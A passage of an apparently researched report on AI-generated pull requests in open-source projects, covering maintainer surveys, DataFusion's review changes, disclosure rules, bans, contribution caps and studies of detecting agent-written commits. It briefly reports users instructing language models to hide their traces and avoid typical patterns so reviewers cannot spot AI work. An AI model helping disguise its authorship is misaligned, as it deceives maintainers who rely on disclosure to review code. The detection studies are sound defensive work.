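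The comparison is weaker for volunteer projects, because maintainers can refuse to review. The flagged pull requests were closed quickly, which suggests that many do. Refusing saves maintainers time, but it can also turn away beginners whose honest first attempts look similar to the flagged pull requests. The lower merge rate for one-time contributors in 2025 could therefore mean that submissions got worse, that maintainers became less patient, or both.

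### The Linux Foundation's estimate of one in four

Maintainers estimate that 25 percent of incoming pull requests are slop, rising to 31 percent in large projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026). Contributions had grown since the arrival of generative AI for 59 percent of maintainers, and for 69 percent of those in large projects. The software company Red Hat sponsored the research.

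The survey's 234 respondents included both maintainers and contributors, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). The Linux Foundation offered them a discount on its online courses for taking part. They were volunteers, so people with strong feelings about AI contributions may have been more likely to answer.

Published accounts also differ on what the 25 percent includes. The press release calls these pull requests "low-quality". Carter, who leads the Foundation's research, describes them in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* as low-quality and AI-generated. Zorz writes "low quality or AI-generated", which would include a good change written by an AI and a bad one written by a person. The estimate could mean quite different things depending on which description matches the question respondents saw.

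The respondents' estimate is also far higher than the rate in the label count. Maintainers of the 10,000 repositories flagged at most 342 of the pull requests opened in any month. The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received a total of about 34,000 a month. Even if all 10,000 repositories had received only that many in total, the flagged pull requests would have been only 1 percent. Most of the gap probably comes from projects that reject slop without labeling it, but respondents may also have overestimated, since a bad pull request is easier to remember than a routine one.

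Carter reports that 64 percent of maintainers of large projects, which Zorz defines as those with more than 50 contributors, told the Foundation that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout has replaced code quality as their main concern. Yet people who use AI also said it cut their reviewing time by more than 40 percent. Both can be true if the review queue grows faster than the time for each review shrinks, or if maintainers save time mainly on simple changes.

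Contributors gave a more reassuring account of their own habits. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, though about one in five said they never mention that they used AI. Even if these answers are honest, most contributors could be careful and still send only a minority of the pull requests, because a few accounts send so many.

### Apache DataFusion

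Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October.

One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours in early September. Several accounts sent work to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 pull requests. Lamb concludes that most of the new pull requests almost certainly came from short instructions to coding agents, with little or no human checking. He infers this from the pace of submissions and from how contributors behave in discussion, but in most cases the project has no proof.

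In his October post *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) reports that his review comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. He used to give newcomers priority because they might become regular contributors, but with the stream of new pull requests, established contributors could wait weeks for a review and larger projects fell behind. He admits that part of the delay comes from his habit of starting too many things at once.

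DataFusion changed its procedures during the autumn. Contributors without the right to merge can now have only three pull requests open for review at a time, so they have to decide which ones matter most. Under the project's AI policy, agents should submit work only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers are now quicker to close pull requests that lack it. Maintainers also use a script to label unusually prolific authors, and they close those authors' pull requests if questions go unanswered or an agent plainly wrote the replies.

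DataFusion also changed where its automated tests run. It had run them for every contributor on computing capacity provided by the Apache Software Foundation, and on some days in the fall, tests waited more than seven hours to start. The project moved them to the contributors' own copies of the repository, where they use the contributors' GitHub capacity. The wait on the main repository then fell back to minutes, which is the least subjective result Lamb reports.

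Lamb also began to ask for changes far more often, including on pull requests that others had already approved. He had noticed that maintainers increasingly seemed to approve work only because another agent had approved it. In one case, the first version changed more than 1,200 lines, mostly in ways hard to verify. After several rounds, the project merged a 191-line version that made the change in behavior easy to see. Lamb also stopped a series of patches for particular kinds of query, each of which had led to new errors, so that the project could design a general solution.

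These changes have not reduced the backlog. On December 1, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he expected it to keep climbing. A limit per account can't do much when the number of accounts keeps growing. The backlog is also an imperfect measure of the new rules' effect, because asking for more revisions keeps each pull request open longer. Lamb doesn't say how many pull requests arrive each week or how long reviewers spend on them, so it is hard to judge how much the changes helped.

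Other projects favor the same low-effort defenses. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners, Afroz and colleagues found that 71 percent were likely to close submissions without reading them if they had obvious warning signs, while only 34 percent were likely to bring in more people to sort submissions. Closing pull requests with little or no review is also the most common measure against slop in the policies examined in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

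Lamb now gives priority to people who use DataFusion, earlier contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He recognizes that this makes it hard for newcomers to build such a history. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers talked for more than two hours at EuroPython, a conference for Python programmers, and kept coming back to the loss of human connection with contributors.

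### Agreement on the load, without a measure of it

Lamb's account, the survey, the developers' posts and the two repository studies all suggest that reviewers have received more submissions since 2025 than they can comfortably handle. In all these sources, much of the burden falls on maintainers and at least some of it on newcomers. The reported scale varies widely, from 76 affected repositories in 10,000 to a quarter of all incoming pull requests.

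None of the researchers in these studies started from a set of pull requests whose true authors were known. They counted what maintainers called slop, what respondents remembered as slop, or changes in totals that AI might explain. They also didn't record how many hours maintainers spent on unwanted AI work compared with unwanted human work. Lamb himself notes that people also write correct code that solves the wrong problem. If an AI-written pull request was good enough for a maintainer to accept without comment, the researchers counted it as ordinary work.

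### Why people send them

Maintainers most often suspect that contributors want a public record to show employers. GitHub displays a person's contributions on their profile, and some recruiters look for candidates there. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes someone who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018 and then sent his project three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right, and the contributor disclosed the use of AI by listing Claude as co-author. Neil closed all three without comment because he believed they had nothing to do with the project. He suspects that some people report security flaws for the same reason, since the public record of a vulnerability usually credits whoever found it.

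Money is another possible motive. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, blames people who use agents to collect quick bounties. This is plausible for projects that pay bounties, but most of the pull requests in these studies brought no direct reward.

Lamb believes most senders mean well, and points out that asking an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects isn't obviously malicious. Raskin and colleagues suggest that some people may be curious about what their agents can do, or may sincerely want to help but go about it badly.

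One Reddit commenter quoted by Afroz and colleagues offered a more sinister explanation, that some people were building realistic GitHub profiles to prepare attacks on the software supply chain, in which an attacker gains a project's trust and slips harmful code into software that others depend on. The commenter gave no evidence of a particular case. But a record of small, useful fixes would look much the same whether the contributor wanted a job or access to the code.

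All these explanations come from people who receive or study pull requests, because none of the researchers asked the senders. Raskin and colleagues also identified authors by GitHub account, so they can't tell whether any of the 1,074 accounts in their sample had the same operator.

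## Disclosure rules, bans and limits on contributions

Maintainers seldom know for certain whether an agent wrote a contribution, so many of them have set rules for the person submitting it. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched 2,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub and found rules on AI use in 245, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, for a total of 281. Such rules are very recent. In a search of 10,000 repositories, they found 92 files that contain only an AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026.

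| Provision | Policies | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 234 | 83% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as review and testing | 189 | 67% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 137 | 49% |
| Holds the contributor responsible | 122 | 43% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 42 | 15% |
| Forbids autonomous agents | 26 | 9% |
| Restricts new or outside contributors | 9 | 3% |
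| Limits the number of pull requests | 3 | 1% |

Many policies contain several of these provisions. Such restrictions are more common than the last two rows suggest, because maintainers can restrict pull requests in GitHub's settings without writing a policy. Bans are also a small minority on Open Source Says No, a site that tracks AI policies. On November 20, 2026, 24 of the 221 projects it listed banned AI-generated contributions, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026).

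### Rules that require disclosure

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the best-known disclosure rules. Its maintainers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that contributors should disclose their tools and that purely machine-generated changes were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026. The current version, *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation, states that contributions "should include an Assisted-by tag", a line in the commit message that reads "Assisted-by: LLM".

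The tag originally had to name the tool and model version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed dropping both, arguing that they gave software companies "free advertising" and reviewers little useful information. Corbet (2026) circulated the change for comment in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, and the kernel has since adopted it, so a commit can still show that a language model helped but no longer which one. Another developer suggested listing what the model had done, such as design or tests. That would help reviewers more than a model name, but the current rules don't require it.

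In August 2026, Deno, a program for running JavaScript, required contributors who used AI tools to disclose this in their pull request descriptions. There was no penalty for using the tools, but maintainers would reject pull requests on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage".

Projects differ on how much contributors have to disclose. RustPython asks them to state which AI tool they used and how much they used it, in both the pull request and the commits. PicoClaw has contributors choose among three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. The game engine Godot presumes changes under 15 lines are trivial. Several projects require disclosure only of "significant" or "substantial" use and leave contributors to decide what that means.

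Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found in *To Ban or not to Ban?* that reviewers use disclosure mainly to decide how closely to read a change. Many projects state that they are not trying to police tools, which may be why they put little effort into catching contributors who don't disclose. The developer who drafted the kernel's document made no commitment to enforce it, and Deno's policy describes no test other than suspicion. In practice, maintainers detect a breach when the code or replies look machine-written, or when the contributor admits it when asked. People soon stopped answering curl's declaration form honestly.

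If a contributor doesn't disclose AI use and nobody notices, a reviewer may read the change less carefully than it needs, which can harm the project. A maintainer may also wrongly suspect AI use and reject a contribution, and the contributor has no good way to prove that they wrote it.

### Bans on generated code

Two smaller code-hosting platforms banned AI-written software in the summer of 2026. One was Codeberg, a nonprofit run by a German association, whose members approved the ban by 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, in a vote that ended on July 22. Its terms now prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, as quoted by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Codeberg cited hosting costs as one reason. Single developers with agents were using as much storage and automated testing as large community projects, while the price of a drive had risen from €700 to €3,700.

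SourceHut went further on September 10, when its terms began to prohibit new projects with "original content written with" language models or other generative AI. The ban covers bug reports and emails as well as code. SourceHut (2026) still lets developers ask a model questions or have it review their work privately, as long as they write the code themselves. It said its reasons were mainly political and ethical, above all AI's effect on the climate, though it also cited resource use.

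Some projects have their own bans. The programming language Zig has a "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy", and the video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI tools for any kind of contribution.

Bans don't normally require contributors to disclose anything. Submitting the work implies that they wrote it, and the platforms can do little to check. Codeberg won't spend much time scanning repositories and expects to tolerate small experiments in practice. Its informal guidelines focus on projects that use far more storage or testing than the people involved could have needed for handwritten code, so a modest AI-written project is unlikely to attract attention. SourceHut relies on an honor system and won't use detection tools, but it will suspend the accounts of people it catches misleading it.

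In *Codeberg Divides*, Ronacher (2026) objects that Codeberg's rule is vague and probably hard to enforce, since he couldn't say what percentage of his own recent projects AI had written. He would have preferred a complete ban or rules aimed directly at spam and excessive resource use. His objection is strong for projects that people and agents write together, but it matters less for a project that an agent built alone, which is the kind Codeberg most wants to exclude.

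If a moderator misjudges a project, most of the harm falls on its developers, who may have to move it elsewhere. Codeberg has already seen people wrongly accused of using language models. Codeberg and SourceHut both say they will act patiently, and SourceHut set no deadline for leaving. A violation that goes unnoticed uses some of the platform's resources and is unfair to those who followed the rule.

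### Rules that hold a person responsible

Other projects let people use any tool and hold them responsible for the result. In August 2026 the policy of Mastodon, the social networking software, made the human contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". By May of that year Keras, a machine-learning library, had a similar rule that responsibility "rests entirely with the human author", as quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026).

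The Linux kernel's rules require both disclosure and human sign-off. Each change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a person can legally make that certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent may find a bug and write and test the fix, but a person must submit it.

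These rules tell maintainers who is responsible for a change but very little about how that person made it. Maintainers can test whether contributors understand their work by asking about it. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, expects contributors to be able to "explain every line of the code". But an agent can write the explanation too, and Lamb suspected this of many replies at DataFusion. That probably helps explain why 78 of the 281 policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, almost twice as many as forbid it in code.

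Maintainers still have to repair the software after a contributor's mistake, even though the contributor is nominally responsible for it. The contributor may lose their reputation or their access to the project, but a volunteer project can't realistically recover the maintainers' time from someone it knows only by an account name.

Rules about responsibility can also conflict with disclosure. Requests, a widely used Python library, accepts work done with language models, but contributors "must remove any LLM co-author tags" and take full ownership of every line. A contributor who follows these rules and doesn't mention the agent elsewhere makes an undeclared contribution without intending to deceive. RustPython also forbids "Co-authored-by", the line that several agents add by default, but requires an "Assisted-by" line.

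### Limits on who may submit, and how much

Limits on volume apply whether a person or an agent wrote the pull request. By February 2026, maintainers on GitHub could "limit pull request creation to collaborators", the people a project has given access to its repository, or turn pull requests off, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. On June 17, GitHub (2026) added a cap for people who can't change the code directly. Maintainers choose "a maximum number of open pull requests", and anyone who reaches it must close one or have it merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

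GitHub extended these controls during the year. On June 29 it let projects restrict issues to collaborators as well, and in August it introduced pull request caps that cover all of an organization's repositories at once (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since October 28, projects have been able to automatically exempt accounts that are old enough or have had enough pull requests merged in the repository.

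Some projects don't accept outside pull requests. PocketBase, a small database server, had disabled them by August 2026 because of "recent LLM spam", so that "only existing collaborators can open a PR". Anyone else could open an issue with a link to their own copy of the code. According to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), the drawing toolkit tldraw and the agent framework Flue also refuse outside pull requests, partly because agents write most of them. The terminal program Ghostty requires a discussion first. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch, a system in which newcomers can take part only after established members vouch for them.

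These limits don't require contributors to disclose anything about their tools, though some projects consider a contributor's history. GitHub enforces its own settings automatically, so maintainers don't have to spot breaches. The remaining way around a cap is to use another account.

Much of the burden falls on honest newcomers. A cap of three hardly affects someone preparing a first pull request, but a collaborators-only setting shuts them out, however good their work is. GitHub said in February that it made restrictions optional because they can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. Chiang is more worried about closing issues, which many people who don't write code use to report problems.

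Chiang also warns against treating such limits as protection from attackers. In two major software supply chain attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from already trusted developer accounts, so a limit on strangers' pull requests would not have stopped them.

### No measured effect of GitHub's limits so far

The day after the cap became available, GitHub published a post by Moraes and Wolf (2026), *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. It presents favorable comments from maintainers but no figures on how many pull requests they received before and after the cap. The comments, which GitHub selected, show that some maintainers like the cap but not how much unwanted work it prevents.

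DataFusion's backlog kept growing under its own cap, but one project's experience isn't enough to show whether caps work. A fair test would compare projects that adopted a cap with similar ones that didn't, count merged work as well as submissions, and check whether new accounts appeared once the old ones reached their limit. GitHub is in the best position to run this test because it knows when each project changed its settings.

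A cap on one repository also does little to limit people who contribute to many, because someone can send one pull request to each of 50 projects without reaching any project's limit. Moraes and Wolf had no solution to this in June, and an organization-wide cap helps only if the projects belong to the same organization.

### How often people comply

Disclosure rules produce useful records only if people follow them, and many seem not to, judging by the available figures. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure in 11 quantum computing projects and eight others from January to September 2026.

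| | Quantum projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects whose pull request form requests disclosure | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |
| Median share of pull requests that disclose AI use | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Median share of commits with an AI attribution line | 0.57% | 1.54% |

Pull requests disclose AI use about ten times as often in projects whose forms all request disclosure as in the other projects. The forms may contribute to this difference, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because rates varied more within each group than between the groups. A few people's habits can also determine a project's rate. In one project, a single contributor accounted for up to 97 percent of the commits that disclosed AI use.

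Even 4.56 percent is probably well below actual use. In a survey reported in the same paper, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI for quantum computing tasks. These respondents may not have contributed to the 11 projects, and they may not use AI for every pull request. Still, it would be surprising if the median project received AI-assisted work in only one of every 230 pull requests. Raskin and colleagues also found disclosure in only about 14 percent of the pull requests that maintainers considered slop.

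There is some direct evidence that policies help. Hora and colleagues report that Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), who studied 385 AI policies, found more disclosure after projects adopted one. Disclosure may still be incomplete, because a policy may mostly reach people who were already willing to mention AI but didn't know they were expected to.

Contributors may choose not to disclose AI use because disclosure attracts attention. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analyzed 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 whose messages mention AI tools. Those that explicitly credited the tool drew 23 percent more questions and 21 percent more comments, though the tone of the responses was neutral. That is a small burden for most people, but someone who doesn't understand the code has good reason to avoid extra questions. The sample excludes AI-written commits that never mention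 AI, so the study can't show how people respond to them.

Explicit credit was far more common for Claude, at 80.5 percent, than for Copilot, at 9 percent. Much of this gap probably comes from the tools' default settings, so it is weak evidence of how honest their users are. A vendor that changes a default could therefore affect how often tools are credited more than hundreds of project policies do.

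### What the rules do to the evidence

Contributors who disclose that they used an agent face some extra scrutiny under a disclosure rule, but under a ban their contribution is rejected. A ban therefore gives people who intend to ignore it a strong reason to turn off the agent's co-author line and rewrite its description, while people who obey the ban stop using agents on that project. Both responses make marked agent work disappear from the project, so an outsider can't tell how much of the agent work has stopped and how much is now unmarked.

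Codeberg has observed users who tell language models to hide their traces and avoid typical patterns, which leads reviewers to look harder for signs of AI. Codeberg doesn't say how many users do this or whether they began after the ban.

At least one kernel maintainer was stripping the "Assisted-by" tags from changes before applying them, as Corbet noted when asking whether simpler tags would end the practice. The final history then contains no sign of AI, even though the contributor complied fully. A researcher who compares compliance across parts of the kernel might blame contributors for a maintainer's decision.

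Volume limits affect the record differently, because they give people a reason to use several accounts. Suppose someone's agents have produced 12 changes for a project with a cap of three. That person can wait for reviews or submit through four accounts. Using four accounts makes one busy operator look like four occasional contributors and hides the unusual pace that might have revealed an agent. There are no figures on how often this happens. GitHub's exemptions for older accounts could also encourage people to set up accounts in advance, though the wait will deter those who only want quick credit.

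### Projects that welcome agents

Some projects see little point in treating AI as a special case. ClickHouse, a database, doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI "a normal developer's tool". The policy of goose, a coding agent, says "it would be odd" if contributors had not used one. Plate, a text editor, treats agents' pull requests as "first-class citizens" and lets contributors include their prompts or session logs. Contributors to such projects have no reason to hide their use of an agent, so these projects may get better information about how people work than projects with bans do. That advantage is smaller where the policy also tells people not to bother mentioning AI.

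Other projects run agents themselves. The AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. Vercel, a web company, set up separate agents to reproduce reported bugs, write fixes and review them, and a person decides whether to merge each fix. Four weeks later, the company reported that these agents wrote 25 to 35 percent of the pull requests it merged and closed 70 to 80 percent of issues. These early figures come from Vercel, which has a commercial interest in showing that agents work, and a closed issue isn't necessarily solved.

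Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, argues that maintainers can learn to trust a particular agent with particular instructions after seeing it fix many similar bugs. They can't build the same trust in an outsider's agent because they don't know its instructions or how carefully its user checked the result. Running their own agents also largely solves the disclosure problem, because maintainers then know which system produced each change.

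Outsiders can still contribute bug reports and ideas under this arrangement. Flue automatically closes their pull requests and turns bug fixes into issues and proposed features into discussions. Astro, a web framework by Flue's creator, Fred Schott, has agents reproduce each reported bug and asks the reporter to confirm the fix before a maintainer looks at it. Schott said that for five years issues had come in faster than the team could handle them, and that the trend had reversed within six months. A clear description of a problem is valuable in such a project, but someone who hoped to learn by writing the code gets less out of contributing.

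Automation doesn't always reduce maintainers' work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Tunc (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, introduced in 2025. Pull requests and the reviewing workload rose sharply at first. Human contributions later declined, while the increase in bots' pull requests lasted. The AI reviewer sped up reviews of people's work, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. These results concern a tool that comments on incoming changes, so they may not apply to projects such as Flue, which use agents in place of outside pull requests.

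## Experiments that try to recognize agent work without its labels

When a contribution carries no attribution mark, the contribution itself is the only public evidence of who wrote it. Three studies from 2026 tested whether a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort items into groups, can recognize agents' pull requests or commits from their content.

### How the experiments work

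Researchers start with contributions whose labels show that an agent wrote them. They remove the labels, train a classifier on part of the collection, run it on the rest and compare its predictions with the removed labels. They usually repeat this, holding back a different part each time, so that every contribution is tested.

A classifier may learn to rely on any label that remains, so for *AgenTag*, Ghaleb deleted the labels in three passes. The first removed co-author lines and "generated with" notices, the second removed links to agent sessions and text from vendors' templates, and the third removed the tools' names wherever they appeared. The third pass also deleted unrelated uses of those names, such as a database "cursor", so the results slightly understate the classifier's performance.

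If pull requests from one repository appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can learn that project's conventions and treat them as signs of agent authorship. Stricter tests keep whole repositories, every contribution by one agent, or all contributions after a certain date out of the training data.

Many of the results use F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

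F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 100 pull requests, the detector had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.80, so its F1 for agent work is 0.59. Researchers can also calculate F1 for the human class, which is 0.94 here, and average the two scores. If they weight each class by its size, the average is 0.90, because 90 of the 100 pull requests are human. This weighted F1 looks high even though more than half of the detector's flags are wrong.

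These experiments also used only agent work that was originally declared, so they can't measure how well undisclosed work can be recognized, whichever test items are chosen. Developers who hide their use of agents may choose different tasks or edit the results more. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing agent commits after deleting their labels is a different task from recognizing undisclosed agent use.

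### Telling five known agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained a model to identify which agent wrote a pull request. It used 33,580 pull requests from AIDev, all written by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code. The model relied on 41 measurements of each pull request, such as the length of its description, how its changes were spread over files, and the share of its commit messages with multiple lines. It reached an F1 score of 97.2 percent.

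That figure weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65 percent of them. The F1 was 0.99 for Codex and Copilot but 0.67 for Claude Code, and the unweighted average over the five agents is about 0.89. The model recognized only 57 percent of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed 137 of the others to Devin.

The experiment included no human pull requests, so the model would assign even a person's work to one of the five agents. Nobody measured how often it would flag human work, so the results don't support Ghaleb's suggestion that maintainers could use the model to flag likely AI-generated pull requests.

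Ghaleb also left agents' marks, such as co-author lines, in the commit messages, which changed what the most important measurement captured. The paper reports that multi-line commit messages were the best clue to Codex and concludes that Codex writes especially detailed ones. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* found the opposite, with a median Codex commit message of only 35 characters. A co-author line turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. With marks included, 84 percent of Devin's messages and 55 percent of Copilot's had several lines, but without them only 28 and 2 percent did. The first paper's model probably recognized Codex largely by the absence of other agents' marks.

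### Telling agents from people

*AgenTag* (August 2026) adds the missing human class, with 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. It uses the title and description, the commit messages, the added code, and the 41 measurements. A neural network converts each pull request into a point in an abstract space and is trained to place work by the same author close together. The system assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average point is nearest. If the pull request is far from every average point, the system flags it as the work of an unknown agent.

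Deleting the marks had little effect on how well the system distinguished most agents. When it used only text, its weighted F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.947, but its F1 for Claude Code fell from 0.717 to 0.446. AIDev finds Claude Code's pull requests by their marks, so all 458 had one, and leaving the marks in inflates a classifier's score.

Ghaleb tested how well the system separates agents from people, using equal numbers of pull requests from each. The full system reached an F1 of 0.89, and the title and description alone gave 0.85. Differences between projects could explain part of this, because AIDev takes its human pull requests from more popular repositories than its agent ones. Matching the repositories by popularity lowered the full system's F1 to 0.86. In the strictest check, Ghaleb used only the 810 repositories that contained both kinds of work and tested on repositories absent from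 training. The title and description alone then gave an F1 of 0.81, so most of the signal remains when the projects are comparable.

Ghaleb also trained the system on four agents at a time and tested whether it could flag the fifth as unfamiliar. The average AUC was 0.84, ranging from about 0.80 for Claude Code to 0.91 for Devin. Ghaleb considers this good enough for "triage rather than adjudication". The test included no human work, so it doesn't show that the system can tell a new agent's work from a person's. With ten labeled examples, the system could learn to identify the new agent without retraining, but its average F1 over the five agents was then only 0.67.

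### Testing 2.7 million commits

In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2,704,768 individual commits from mature public repositories, dated between June 2025 and August 2026. They kept agent and human commits in the proportions they found, with agents making 5.9 percent of the commits. Every test used repositories that were not in the training data.

The best detector, with the AUC of 0.859 and precision of 0.332 mentioned earlier, was fairly simple. It gives weight to words that are frequent in a commit but rare elsewhere. It caught about 80,000 of the roughly 160,000 agent commits in the test set, a recall of 0.497, but also flagged about 160,000 commits labeled as human. Those were only about 6 percent of the human commits, which outnumbered agent commits 16 to 1.

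On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a powerful general model, reached an AUC of 0.802 when given 16 labeled examples, about the same as the word-based detector's 0.799. A detector built on CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, scored highest on that sample, at 0.852, after being trained on 100,000 labeled commits.

The researchers ranked commits with a second detector, which uses 32 measurements such as message length and number of changed files. Of the 1 percent of commits it scored as most suspicious, 32 percent were agents'. Reviewing all the commits in that top 1 percent would have found only about 5 percent of the agents' work.

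### Why the two teams reach different conclusions

Ghaleb concludes that reliable attribution is feasible, while Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection cannot replace recorded attribution. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they tested.

| | Ghaleb (*AgenTag*) | Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Item to classify | A pull request with all its commits | A single commit |
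| Agent share in the agent-versus-human test | 50% | 5.9% |
| Repositories in the main test | May also appear in training | Never appear in training |
| Claude Code's share of the agent items collected | 1.4% | 83% |
| Main result | F1 of 0.89 | AUC of 0.859, precision of 0.332 |

A pull request contains more evidence than a commit because it has a title, a description and often several commit messages. Ghaleb's task was also easier because *AgenTag* included hardly any pull requests by Claude Code, the hardest agent to identify without its marks. Claude Code wrote most of the agent commits in the later study.

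The difference in agent share has a large effect on precision. Suppose AgenTag makes mistakes equally often in both directions, so that an F1 of 0.89 means it recognizes 89 percent of agent pull requests and wrongly flags 11 percent of human ones. If agents wrote only 5.9 percent of the items, its precision would be 34 percent, meaning about two in three of its flags would be wrong. That is almost the same precision as the best detector in the commit study, but AgenTag would still be better because it would find 89 percent of the agent work, while the other detector found half.

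If agents wrote 40 percent of the pull requests, which is roughly their share on GitHub in September 2026, the precision would be 84 percent. But a classifier is needed only for unmarked pull requests. The agents' share of those is unknown and probably lower, which would reduce the precision. Precision would fall further in a search for a concealed program, whose work would be rarer still.

Horikawa and colleagues also ran their detectors on a balanced sample, where the highest weighted F1 was 0.780, close to the 0.769 that *AgenTag* reports for commit messages alone. On the full test set, the word-based detector's weighted F1 was 0.919, even though two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled human. The two studies' results are therefore fairly consistent, and the later study's conclusion is safer for anyone judging a particular contribution. Ranking pull requests for a closer look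 and telling the most common agents apart can fairly be called feasible.

### Longer messages and larger changes

The detectors work mainly because agents write more about their changes than people do. In the typical repository that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. The word-based detector performed just as well without the code.

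| What the word-based detector could see | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The detector with 32 measurements also depended mostly on the message. Removing the measurements that describe it reduced the detector's AUC from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group made hardly any difference. A much simpler detector that used only the counts of message words, changed lines and changed files reached 0.789.

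To control for size, the researchers matched each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month whose message and change were of similar size. On these pairs, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543 for the detector that used measurements, barely better than guessing, while the word-based detector scored 0.600. Copilot was easier to recognize, with an AUC of 0.692 from the measurements and 0.737 from the words.

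This result shows that the detector has mostly learned to recognize long messages and large changes. It will tend to flag a careful person who explains every commit and to miss an agent that writes briefly. Message length is still valid evidence, and a detector that uses it does find agent commits.

The same comparison shows that leftover marks can easily inflate a result. Copilot lists the person who started a task as co-author, so 85 percent of its sampled messages had a co-author line, compared with 6 percent of human messages. Copilot also often begins with a commit called "Initial plan". When the researchers left these lines in, the word-based detector's AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

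Ghaleb also found that code was the weakest evidence, with an F1 of 0.65 for separating agents from people, compared with 0.85 for the title and description. For telling agents apart, Ghaleb tried four ways of representing code, including one that follows how data moves through a program, and none worked well. AgenTag reads only the first 4,000 characters of added code and uses general-purpose models that Ghaleb didn't retrain for the task, so a better method might find more evidence in the code. Still, two studies with different data and methods found the same pattern.

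In studies that tried to identify human programmers, by contrast, coding style was usually the best clue. Ghaleb suggests that agents are trained to produce conventional code, so they differ more in how they describe their work.

### Detectors that look only at code

Other researchers have built detectors for isolated pieces of code, with no commit message or description, and some report strong results. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one task) and reached an AUC of 0.96.

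This result, which seems to contradict the finding that code carries little signal, came from a much easier test. The researchers took 4,000 functions written by people, mostly from 2018, had one language model describe each in English, and had another write a function from the description. They trained the classifier on 80 percent of the functions and tested it on the rest. All the AI functions, in both training and testing, came from the same process and from three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. In a real commit, an agent edits existing code, follows the project's conventions and may change only a few lines of a function.

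Detectors perform worse as the tests become more varied. *AICD Bench* (2026), which collects two million samples from 77 AI models in nine programming languages, shows that existing detectors perform poorly in conditions that differ from their training data.

Files that mix human and AI code are harder still. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) used Python files from public repositories that predate modern language models. The researchers had three AI models replace between a tenth and all of the code in each file with new code for the same purpose, then tested whether two leading detectors could identify the AI-written lines. The better detector reached an F1 of 0.56 on single lines. It reached 0.48 on longer passages, even though the researchers had divided these exactly where the author changed, which a detector would not know in a real file.

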